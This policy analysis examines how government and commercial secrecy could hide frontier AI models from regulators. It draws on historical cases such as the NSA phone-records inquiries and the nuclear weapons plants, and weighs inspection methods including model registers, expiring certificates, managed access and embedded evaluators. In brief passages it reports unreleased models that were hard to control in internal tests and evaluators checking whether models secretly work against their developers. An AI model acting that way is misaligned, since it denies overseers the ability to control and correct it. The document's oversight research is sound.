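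The institute, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy, argues that even the federal government can miss these models. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access to models that a developer plans to release to outsiders. The export controls of June 2026 named two Anthropic models, and the institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month without being covered by them. It adds that the government has no view of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

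The gap may have grown since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources were anonymous, but there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

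Oversight would become much harder if a company stopped releasing its best models. At present, a company's silence about a model usually ends when the model goes on sale, since California then requires a public report and customers start to find faults. If the model were never sold, state officials would have to rely mainly on the confidential quarterly summaries, which do not have to list the company's models. The EU would have to show that the company's internal use brought the model within the Act.

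The companies might answer that they are being careful. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Holding back a dangerous model may well be the right decision, and the companies may have told some regulators or federal testers about these models in confidence. But a civilian overseer who has not been told about them cannot judge whether a company is following its own rules.

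Commercial secrecy probably hides more models than national-security exemptions do, but classification hides them more securely. A regulator with the right powers can demand a company's trade secrets. An employee who discusses an unreleased product may be fired or sued, while one who describes a classified project to an unauthorized person may go to prison. Commercial secrets also tend to lose their value within months, whereas classification can last for decades.

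The America First Policy Institute wants developers to tell the government about any model, even an unfinished one, that equals or beats their existing best on the classified benchmark. It suggests doing this through a broader reading of the voluntary framework, a presidential requirement to provide access, or regular reports, perhaps monthly. The information would go to federal bodies such as the NSA, the Treasury and the government's AI testing centre, but not directly to state regulators or the EU. The proposal could reduce the chance that a company surprises the federal government, but it would do little to reveal a model that the government itself wanted to hide.

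### How serious the risk is

Cost is a strong reason to doubt that a developer has secretly trained a frontier model from scratch for an agency. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. The agreements that the Pentagon signed with four developers in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. An agency could hide a larger sum in a classified budget, but the model would soon fall behind commercial ones. Adapting an existing model costs less, so cost is little reason to doubt that an agency has a secret adapted version.

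Developers also have commercial reasons to disclose their models, though weaker ones than they once had. A developer normally wants to sell its best model, and a secret government version brings in money from only one customer. But a company can now profit from a model without selling it, by using it to write code and speed up its own research. The America First Policy Institute says Anthropic has reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its production code in the second quarter of 2026. If a company already had reasons to keep its best model internal, it would give up less by agreeing to an agency's request for secrecy.

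Many people consider the number of witnesses the best protection against concealment. The institute says that thousands of employees may know about a new model before the government does, and Mills's article shows that some of them will talk to a reporter. This protection is weaker when fewer people know the secret. For example, if each person had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret in a given year, independently of the others, a secret shared by 1,000 people would almost certainly come out within the year, but one shared by 30 would have about a 26 per cent chance. Real employees influence each other, and the threat of prosecution would make everyone on a classified project less likely to talk. A small team adapting a known model could therefore keep its secret much longer than a company training a new one.

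Cleared overseers make concealment riskier for an agency, because a committee or an inspector general may ask for records at any time and officials who lie to them can face prosecution. But without a regular list of developers' models, overseers could miss even a model they had the right to inspect, unless a witness or an unexplained payment led them to ask about it.

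## Earlier cases of official secrecy blocking civilian regulators

Official secrecy kept American overseers from doing their work long before frontier AI models existed. Court orders, hearings and audits document four cases in some detail. Rockwell International, an aerospace manufacturer, was the contractor in two of them, those involving the nuclear plants and the satellite agency's headquarters.

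| Case | Civilian overseers | What stood in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone records, from 2006 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and officials in five states | Classification, the state secrets privilege and then a 2008 law |
| Nuclear weapons plants, from the 1940s | Environmental regulators and later a federal safety board | The Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Department's own orders |
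| A spy-satellite agency's headquarters, 1990–94 | The Senate intelligence committee and a Virginia county | A contractor's name on the project and vague budget entries |
| Company accounts, since 1977 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A written exemption from an agency head |

### Telephone records and the National Security Agency

In May 2006, USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting phone records from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth to study the calling patterns of millions of Americans and detect terrorists. Federal law requires phone companies to keep customer information confidential, and the FCC enforces that duty. Representative Edward Markey asked the commission to investigate.

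Within two weeks, FCC chairman Kevin Martin refused to investigate the NSA's collection of phone records. He wrote that the commission had "no power to order the production of classified information" (RCR Wireless, *FCC refuses to investigate NSA collection of phone records*). Markey complained that the FCC had given up "without asking a single question" (RCFP, *Secrecy Blocks FCC Probe of NSA's Record Collecting*, 2006).

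Both men had a point. The FCC could not have established what the NSA received without the NSA's cooperation, and a company forbidden to discuss a secret programme could not have defended itself properly. But the FCC could have asked how the companies handled government requests in general, or whether they had described their practices accurately to customers.

In March 2007 Martin asked the attorney general whether the FCC could begin an investigation, according to *Reps. Markey, Dingell and Stupak also ask privacy advocates for their input* (2007), from Ed Markey's office. That October he again refused to investigate, this time relying on a warning from Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, of an "unnecessary risk of damage to the national security" (JURIST's *FCC again refuses investigation of telecom involvement in NSA domestic spying* (2007)). McConnell noted that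 the government had consistently claimed the state secrets privilege in lawsuits about the alleged programme, according to BetaNews' *No FCC Action on Allegations NSA Investigated Non-suspects* (2007). The privilege concerns evidence in court, and an FCC inquiry is not a lawsuit, but Martin accepted McConnell's judgement of the danger.

State officials were more persistent. *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, a 2009 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes inquiries in Maine, New Jersey, Connecticut, Vermont and Missouri. Maine's was the most modest. Verizon had told the state's utilities commission that it had not given customers' phone records to the NSA, and the commission ordered the company to confirm this and six similar statements under oath. The federal government sued, and in February 2007 a judge temporarily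 blocked the order.

There was a security reason for the lawsuit over the oath. If companies that had not helped the NSA could swear that they hadn't, anyone could work out from the others' silence which ones had.

In July 2007 Judge Vaughn Walker declined to stop the state inquiries and postponed the question of state secrets until an appeals court had ruled in a related case against AT&T. Vermont's utilities board then resumed a narrower inquiry into how the companies responded to requests for customer information in general, and whether Verizon's earlier answers had been misleading.

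Congress ended these inquiries in July 2008 with *Public Law 110–261*. Section 803 prohibits states from investigating a communications company's "alleged assistance" to an intelligence agency, requiring the company to disclose such assistance, or penalising the company for it. The law defines "State" to include utility commissions.

Section 802 protects companies from private lawsuits. A court must dismiss a case if the attorney general certifies one of several facts, unless the evidence for the certification is too weak. For example, the attorney general may certify that the company did not help at all, or that the president authorised the programme between September 2001 and January 2007 and officials told the company in writing that it was lawful. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the court must not reveal which fact was certified. A customer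 who loses such a case may therefore never learn whether the company handed over any records.

In June 2009 Walker applied the new law and stopped all five states' inquiries. He blocked even the questions that looked harmless, because every inquiry had begun as an attempt to learn about cooperation with the NSA. He added that a state could ask the same questions in a new inquiry with a different origin.

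In exchange, the 2008 law required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the programme and report to congressional committees within a year. They found that President Bush had authorised the NSA to collect domestic phone records, according to the ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2015). The public first saw a partly declassified version of the full report in April 2015, almost nine years after Martin's first refusal. The Justice Department's inspector general released it because The New York Times had sued. By then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked a court order showing that the agency was still collecting phone records in 2013.

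The comparison with AI is weak in one respect. The phone companies were hiding a use of ordinary business records, and regulators already knew from a newspaper which companies to question and what to ask. They would have no such starting point with an undisclosed model.

However, section 803 may apply directly to AI developers. Congress set an end date for the surveillance powers in the same law but not for this section. The companies it protects include providers of "remote computing service", broadly storage or processing sold to the public over a network, and a developer that sells access to its models through the cloud could well qualify. California could not then investigate a news report that the developer had adapted a model for the NSA, whatever SB 53 provides. Walker's reasoning suggests that the state could still collect the summaries of internal risks that it requires from every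 large developer, though probably not any passages about help given to an intelligence agency. The section protects only work for intelligence agencies, so it does not cover work for much of the Pentagon. These readings are untested, but a state that plans to rely on leaks to find hidden models should take them seriously.

### Nuclear weapons plants

From the 1940s the federal government owned the plants that made nuclear weapons, hired companies to run most of them, and judged their safety itself. The Atomic Energy Commission did this at first, and the Department of Energy took over in 1977. The regulator that licenses civilian reactors did not license the weapons plants. The Energy Department also argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plants from the federal hazardous waste law, until a judge in Tennessee rejected the argument in 1984.

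The government had good reason to keep weapon designs secret. But the fences and clearances that protected the designs also kept outsiders from seeing how the plants stored plutonium and disposed of waste.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs, and Rockwell ran it from 1975. After a serious fire there in 1969, chemists who did not work for the plant found plutonium in the soil outside its boundary. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency needed a criminal investigation to find out what was happening at the plant, which another part of the executive branch owned. On 6 June 1989 their agents searched it with a warrant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten such crimes in 1992 and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

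Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, nine months before the raid, so the raid cannot have prompted it. Both followed years of growing doubt about the weapons plants. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had drawn particular attention to the old reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

The board is the closest American model for a cleared overseer of dangerous technology. It is independent of the Energy Department, has up to five members appointed by the president, and employs technical staff who can hold the clearances they need. At the Pantex plant in Texas, for example, staff monitor activities involving nuclear explosives, according to HSToday. In 2018 the board had about 100 full-time employees, including eight resident inspectors at five sites (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*). It cannot give the department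 orders, but it can make formal recommendations, each of which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

This arrangement has lasted for more than 35 years, which is strong evidence that civilian experts can sometimes inspect highly classified work. Requiring a secretary to answer publicly also has some effect even when the details are secret, because a secretary who rejects safety advice has to take responsibility for the decision.

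The board's later disputes show how an agency can restrict an overseer whose staff have every clearance they need. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the board. The order defined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundary, according to DNFSB's *Board Concerns with Order 140.1*, which would have ended the board's oversight of worker safety at the plants. The order also let the department refuse access to less hazardous facilities and to documents written before a decision. Contractors had to get the department's permission before speaking to the board's staff, Exchange Monitor reported.

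Protecting some drafts is defensible, since officials may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read every version. The new definition of the public is much harder to defend. Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, disagreed with the DNFSB about what the order meant, but none of the board's members accepted his interpretation. The board argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave it, not the department it oversees, the authority to decide scope.

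The government's auditors largely sided with the board. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not and departed from long-standing practice. Congress had already strengthened the law in December 2019 to promise the board prompt and unfettered access. The Department of Energy replaced the order in June 2020, and its guide to the new version, the *Desk Reference*, acknowledges that the board has a right to the information it considers necessary. The revision did not end the concerns, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020).

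The two sides later reached an agreement that seemed to settle the dispute. Four years after the agreement, the board wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, and the dispute appeared to have resumed, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access*.

The department limited what the board could see without classifying anything new. It changed a definition, exempted some buildings and controlled who could talk to whom. An agency could limit a cleared AI overseer in the same way, for example by deciding that a tuned version of a model was too minor to count as a model. A law creating such an overseer would need to specify who settles disputes about the overseer's scope.

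In other ways, the board had an easier task than an AI overseer would. Nuclear plants are large, few and fixed in place, and the government owns them, whereas a developer can copy a model to another building in hours. Leaking plutonium can be measured in the soil outside the fence, but a dangerous model may leave no trace outside a data centre. Nuclear engineers also had decades of experience with accidents and agreed on many of the standards for a safe plant. The board also deals only with safety. An AI overseer with the same remit could check whether a model might escape its operators' control, but would have no reason to ask whether a few officials had exclusive use of it.

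### The National Reconnaissance Office headquarters

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates American spy satellites. The government did not admit that the agency existed until September 1992. By then, the NRO had spent almost two years on a new headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, with four towers and about a million square feet of space.

A subsidiary of Rockwell bought the land and managed the project under its own name, and Fairfax County officials believed the offices were for Rockwell (Los Angeles Times (1995)). The county gave the project an environmental award for planting at least 1,500 trees, which also screened the site. *Westfields*, an article for the NRO's own history journal, explains that the agency used a contractor because a government building needs a named tenant and the NRO could not be named when planning began (Moreno (2015)). That reason became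 much weaker once the government acknowledged the agency, but the building stayed secret for nearly two more years.

The Senate intelligence committee could lawfully see everything about the project, but at a public hearing on 10 August 1994 it complained that the NRO had not properly told it the size and cost. Dennis DeConcini, the chairman, said the committee had known of the move and supported it but had received only fragments of information, some of them inconsistent (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995)). In November 1992 the agency gave the committee's staff a figure of $175 per square foot, without a total. The staff later multiplied this by 1.06 million square feet and got about $186 million. In 1994 the NRO gave them a chart showing $347 million, and a few months later the official figure was $310 million. The figures are not fully comparable,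 because the price per square foot left out furniture and some other costs, but no senator could have worked out the final cost from that price.

John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that the NRO had never sought specific approval for this project, although Congress had said in 1990 that the agency's purchases of land and buildings needed prior approval. The NRO had put the money in its "base" budget, which covered the ordinary costs of running the agency.

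The NRO replied that it had repeatedly told Congress about the building. Jeffrey Harris, its director, admitted that the agency should have presented the budget more clearly but said it had never deliberately hidden anything. His predecessor, Martin Faga, had written 22 letters to congressional committees about the project. The agency treated the headquarters like any other supporting cost because a building does not add to what satellites can see. Dan Glickman, who chaired the House intelligence committee, defended the agency against the charge of deception in a speech recorded in the Congressional Record (1994).

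The Defense Department and the CIA reviewed the project together and reported in November 1994. According to Moreno, the reviewers found no intention to mislead Congress and considered the cost per square foot reasonable. They also found that the NRO had broken the budget rules for intelligence agencies, that no independent party had checked how much space it needed, and that the building had room for at least 500 more people. They thought an openly acknowledged project might have received an independent check that led to a smaller building.

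The reviewers came from the two organisations that jointly ran the NRO, so their criticisms are more credible than their finding of innocence. But Glickman had no obvious reason to protect the agency, and the letters existed. Most likely, the NRO told Congress about the project in pieces, the committees approved the pieces, and nobody added them up. DeConcini conceded that his committee should have asked more questions.

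There are two accounts of how the committee noticed the headquarters. DeConcini said its staff started a planned audit of all intelligence buildings in November 1993 and turned to it the following April. According to a magazine article that Moreno cites in a footnote, a Senate staff member saw the construction in January 1994 on his way to the airport and was astonished by its size. Both may be true, since someone already auditing buildings would be more likely to notice one.

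DeConcini and Warner proposed to withhold $50 million of the agency's funds and cap the project at $310 million. Congress then required intelligence agencies to list separately any construction project costing more than $750,000 (Congressional Record, 1994). By asking about the building, the committee also found a pool of unspent NRO money that one Senate aide called a "pot of gold", the Los Angeles Times reported. *Get Smarter*, by secrecy researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, calls the affair a textbook example of needless secrecy blocking oversight and harming the agency it was meant to protect. That description seems fair for the two years after 1992, but less so for the period when the agency's existence was still secret.

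A similar budget entry could conceal an AI model. If an agency paid a developer to adapt a model and listed the cost under routine software, a committee with full clearances could approve the spending without learning that a new version existed. Congress could easily apply the same remedy by requiring a separate budget line for any contract to train or tune a model.

But the building was far easier to discover than a model would be. Anyone could see it from the road, and politicians felt able to judge whether an office block was too big. Glickman observed at the time that people find it much harder to relate to an obscure satellite system. A model is more like the satellite system, and if its developer paid for it, it would not appear in any agency's budget.

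### Company accounts

Congress passed the accounting rules in section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act in 1977, after investigators found that American companies had disguised foreign bribes in their books. The rules require companies with publicly traded shares to keep accurate records and maintain controls over how employees spend money. Section 13(b)(3) excuses a company from these duties when it is cooperating with a national security agency under a written directive from the agency's head. Without this exemption, an accurate entry might reveal a secret customer or the purpose of a payment.

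The exemption has several safeguards. The agency head needs authority from the president, and each directive must set out the specific facts that justify it. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency must keep a file of all its directives and send a summary to the two congressional intelligence committees every October. It does not have to tell the SEC, the civilian regulator that enforces the accounting rules, about the directives.

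The public learned of the exemption almost by accident, when BusinessWeek noticed a memorandum in the Federal Register. In it, President Bush delegated his authority under the exemption to John Negroponte, then the director of national intelligence. The memorandum was dated 5 May 2006 and appeared a week later under a title that revealed very little. In the magazine's article, reposted as Infowarrior's *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, William McLucas, a former SEC head of enforcement, warned that some companies might "play fast and loose with their numbers".

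The memorandum was published the day after USA Today's story about phone records, and Marketplace (2006) discussed it together with the FCC's refusal to investigate. There is no good evidence that the two were connected. The BusinessWeek reporter Marketplace interviewed also overstated the exemption, describing it as covering what companies disclose to investors. The exemption lifts only the duties on records and internal controls, and leaves in place the duty to file financial reports and the ban on fraud.

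The public does not seem to know whether any official has ever issued a directive, to a phone company or anyone else. The intelligence committees should know, if agencies have sent them the yearly summaries. The publicity in 2006 did not lead Congress to repeal the exemption.

For AI, the exemption could hide an unexplained payment or a large block of computing with no recorded customer, which an auditor or SEC investigator might otherwise ask about. But it applies only to companies that must report to the SEC, and ordinary accounts rarely identify individual models anyway. The SEC's job is to protect investors, so even complete records might not lead it to ask whether a model was dangerous.

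The safeguards are a more useful comparison than the exemption. SB 53 lets a federal contract override its reporting duties without a written justification, an expiry date or notice to anyone, and the EU's military exclusion has no such conditions either. Lawmakers could keep those exemptions but make them easier to check by borrowing all three conditions from an American law that is almost 50 years old.

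### What the cases share and what selection hides

In the telephone, nuclear and NRO cases, secrecy began with things many reasonable people would protect, such as a surveillance method, a bomb design or the existence of a spy agency. It then spread to things there was much less reason to keep secret, including general privacy practices, drums of waste and the price of an office building. Overseers of AI should expect the same pattern. For example, a developer with a good reason to hide what an agency does with its model may also hide the model's safety tests, with much less justification.

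Overseers also seldom learned the important facts from routine reports, depending instead on journalists, independent chemists, FBI agents or an audit. Public exposure alone did not improve oversight. The outcome depended heavily on Congress, which took powers away from the states in the telephone case but created a new overseer for the nuclear plants.

These cases came to light mainly because something went wrong, so they do not show how often secrecy causes harm. Secrecy that worked, or that did no damage, leads to fewer hearings and lawsuits. Suppose agencies and companies made 100 secret arrangements, of which 20 were harmful, and that half of the harmful ones but only one in 20 of the harmless ones became public. Outsiders would then know about ten harmful arrangements and four harmless ones, so about 71 per cent of the known cases would involve harm, although the true share was 20 per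 cent. Outsiders would also be unaware of the other ten harmful arrangements. Known cases can therefore make secrecy look worse than it is while still understating the total damage.

The history of the National Reconnaissance Office also partly supports secrecy. The government hid the agency's existence for about 31 years, and even the senators who criticized its headquarters praised its satellites and considered them vital to national security. If the agency had built a smaller headquarters, people might now consider its secrecy entirely successful.

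All four cases come from the United States, where strong freedom-of-information laws, independent courts and public legislative hearings helped produce the records of them. A similar dispute in a country without these might never have become public. The cases are therefore better evidence of how secrecy can block an overseer than of how often it does.

The yearly summaries under section 13(b)(3) could supply some of the missing evidence. Even if the intelligence committees published only the number of directives in force each year, outsiders could compare the exemptions that caused trouble with the total that officials had granted.

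## Ways to inspect secret work without publishing it

An overseer can find out that a secret model exists, or that competent people have tested it, without learning what an agency does with it. Arrangements for this range from a one-line entry in a register to inspectors who can enter the building on their own. They all have to cope with developers that might exaggerate how much of their work secrecy rules cover, and with agencies that might want only a small group to know that a project exists.

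### Declaring that a model exists

The least intrusive method is to tell a regulator that a model exists without revealing how it is used. The regulator would ask every frontier developer for a confidential list of the models it has trained or substantially adapted, including any made for a government. The entry for a classified model might contain only a serial number, the quarter in which training ended, the approximate amount of computing used and an official to contact with questions. The model's purpose, training data and test results would stay hidden.

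The developer could add a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that is computed from the weights but cannot be used to reconstruct them. A cleared inspector could later recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the model was the declared version. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so each retrained version would need its own entry.

Nuclear inspectors already rely on regular declarations. Under the Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a government must update its declarations by 15 May each year. If nothing has changed, it must submit a "null" declaration, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. An AI law could likewise require developers with nothing new to declare to say so in writing.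 A developer would then have to make a false statement to hide a model, rather than just stay silent.

A list also makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate how much of its work is classified. A developer that called a whole family of models classified would have to mark the individual entries, and the regulator could check each one with the official named beside it. The method is weak against an agency, because officials can classify the fact that a model exists, and the employees who compile the list may never have heard of it. The officials might have a good reason to do this, since a spy who obtained the list and saw three new government entries in one quarter would know that new government work was under way.

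### Certificates that expire

A regulator who receives a claim of secrecy can ask the agency that supposedly requires the secrecy to confirm the claim. A named official would sign a certificate identifying the model by its serial number, citing the legal ground and listing the duties the certificate lifts. The certificate would expire after a year unless the official renewed it, and someone from another department would review each renewal. The regulator would see the certificate but not the secret reasons behind it.

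Directives under the federal accounting exemption already expire in this way. US defence purchasing rules are also useful because they force an official to make a decision about a particular site. When a contractor tells a Pentagon programme manager that it must report an activity to the IAEA, the manager must either assess whether inspectors can have access or justify in writing why the site should be excluded.

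Certificates work very well against a developer that overstates how much of its work is secret, because the company cannot produce one for work that no agency has classified. They are less useful if the official who signs them is the one who wants the model hidden. Officials may also renew certificates out of habit, though requiring fresh reasons for each renewal would help a little. The company certificates in the October 2026 Senate bill would be no more effective against an agency.

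A fair objection to requiring a signature is that an intelligence service cannot wait for one when it discovers an attack in progress. The law could let the agency act first and certify within a few days. President Biden's 2024 framework set a similarly short deadline, giving AI officers three days to report a waiver.

### Counting the exemptions

A legislature could require agencies and developers each to publish annual totals of the exemptions they relied on. Outsiders could then follow the trend and compare the two totals without learning anything about individual projects. If developers reported that agencies had exempted 12 models but agencies reported nine, either the two sides had counted differently or developers had claimed three exemptions that no agency had granted, and a cleared auditor could find out which. To make the totals comparable, the law would have to define whether an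 exemption means a contract, a model or a version of a model.

A count of exemptions doesn't measure how serious each one is. One might cover a payroll chatbot and another a model for attacking power grids. The count also doesn't measure the number of projects, since an agency could put ten under a single exemption. Very small totals can reveal sensitive information, for example when only one developer works for a particular agency. Officials could publish a range in those cases. An agency determined to hide a project would leave it out of the total, and outsiders couldn't tell.

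### A classified annex

A developer or agency could publish an unclassified report and put the secret parts in an annex for an overseer with a security clearance. The annex might contain the full test results, a description of each government version and the reasons for every redaction. The overseer could then judge whether the public report was a fair summary of the annex.

A recent case involving commercial rather than classified secrets shows why this comparison is worth making. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, and it gave METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of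 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, and only someone who had read both versions could have known that.

METR could warn readers about the difference. An overseer who finds a similar gap in a classified annex may not be allowed to warn the public, who might then take the overseer's silence for approval. This is perhaps the most serious objection to the method. The law could help by approving certain statements in advance. METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. A cleared overseer could publish the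 same two facts about an annex without revealing a secret, and take the details to the congressional intelligence committees.

Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. This risk is a good reason to make overseers read an annex in a secure room that belongs to the developer or the agency, but a weak reason to have no annex at all.

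The annex does little to expose a project that an agency wants to hide. The agency's own officials write or approve the annex, so they can omit the project from it as easily as from a public report.

### Managed access to chemical sites

Managed access lets the inspected party shield its secrets during an inspection, but requires it to give inspectors enough information to answer their question. The best-known version is in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Member governments file detailed declarations each year about industrial sites that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of those sites to check the declarations, according to DESNZ, the British department responsible for them. These visits do not help much with a secret factory, since nobody would have declared it.

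The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of "any facility, declared or undeclared", on the other's territory, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The inspected state has no veto, and only the treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

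Part X of the convention's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out how an inspected state may protect its secrets. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that a laboratory cannot work out what else the site makes. It may ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose, and in exceptional cases it may admit only some of the inspectors to a particular area.

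In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Citing national security as the reason for keeping a room closed is not enough to meet this duty.

Challenge inspections are well known, and governments have practised them, but no member requested a real one in the convention's first 25 years. This is probably because accusing another state is politically risky and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by inspecting routinely, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

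### Managed access to a model

An AI inspector could ask a similarly narrow question, such as whether a developer is running a large training job that it has not declared. The company would show how many chips were running, for how long and how much power they used, but could withhold customers' names and the contents of every prompt. If the question were about a model's hacking ability, cleared staff could run an agreed test and report only whether the model had passed a threshold, much as a chemist reports only whether a listed substance is present.

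Belfield suggested that inspectors visiting data centres should check that what they find matches the companies' regular usage reports, and that no one has tampered with the chips. An inspector who found 3,000 chips running in a hall reported as idle would have a specific discrepancy to investigate, without having seen any customer's work.

Inspectors who choose rooms at random can cover a large site at modest cost. Suppose a developer runs an undeclared job in one of 20 computer halls, and inspectors enter five each year. They have a 25 per cent chance of entering the right hall each year. Over four years the chance rises to about 68 per cent, if the job stays where it is and each year's choice is independent. But moving a model between halls is far easier than moving a chemical reactor, so inspectors would have to seal the records of every hall before announcing their choice.

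AI inspectors also have no equivalent of the chemists' agreed list of substances and standard instruments. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements. Inspectors with managed access could therefore determine fairly reliably how much computing a model used, but they could judge its safety much less reliably, and outside scientists could not examine the evidence.

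Managed access would be hard on a developer that exaggerates how much of its work is secret, because the developer would have to justify each thing it hid from inspectors. An agency could defeat the method if the law kept inspectors out of its part of the building. The United States made a similar exclusion when it opened its civil nuclear industry to the IAEA.

### What the United States may withhold from nuclear inspectors

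The United States, which has nuclear weapons, was not obliged to accept the Additional Protocol. According to the U.S. Code, it joined voluntarily to show its commitment to non-proliferation and to open its civil nuclear activities to the inspections that countries without nuclear weapons accept. NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains that the American text is nearly identical to the standard one, except for an article that excludes sites and locations associated with activities of "direct national security significance".

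Under this exclusion, the government does not have to declare such an activity or let anyone inspect it. The IAEA may not receive information of that significance about Defense Department or Energy Department sites, or any Restricted Data, the special category of nuclear secrets. The government must still declare peaceful nuclear activities and give inspectors enough access to check them. If a civilian plant has sensitive equipment, the government can arrange managed access, but that access must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion.

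Congress also requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times, and requires the president to have experts assess at least every five years whether secrets are still safe (U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*). Inspectors may take environmental samples, which could reveal what a site has been doing, only after the president reports to congressional committees that the samples would not expose anything of direct national security significance (U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*).

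Under the chemical convention, a state can hide details but has to answer the inspectors' question even at a military base, whereas the American nuclear exclusion lets it keep the whole base out of the system without acknowledging that it has done so. That is tolerable for nuclear material because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA is not trying to find out whether it does. But an AI overseer's main question may be what is inside the excluded area, so an exclusion copied from the nuclear protocol would shield the models that most concern the overseer. The word "direct" and the reports to Congress would still be worth copying into laws that already have a broad exemption.

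### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 several frontier developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

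Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators and announced the first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The company cannot veto those conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

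OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower, and Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
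| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | At first, only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
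| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators have negotiated some useful protections. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce will report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

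Critics think the access is still too limited for evaluators to find what a company has not shown them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She added that employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to report a hidden model. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

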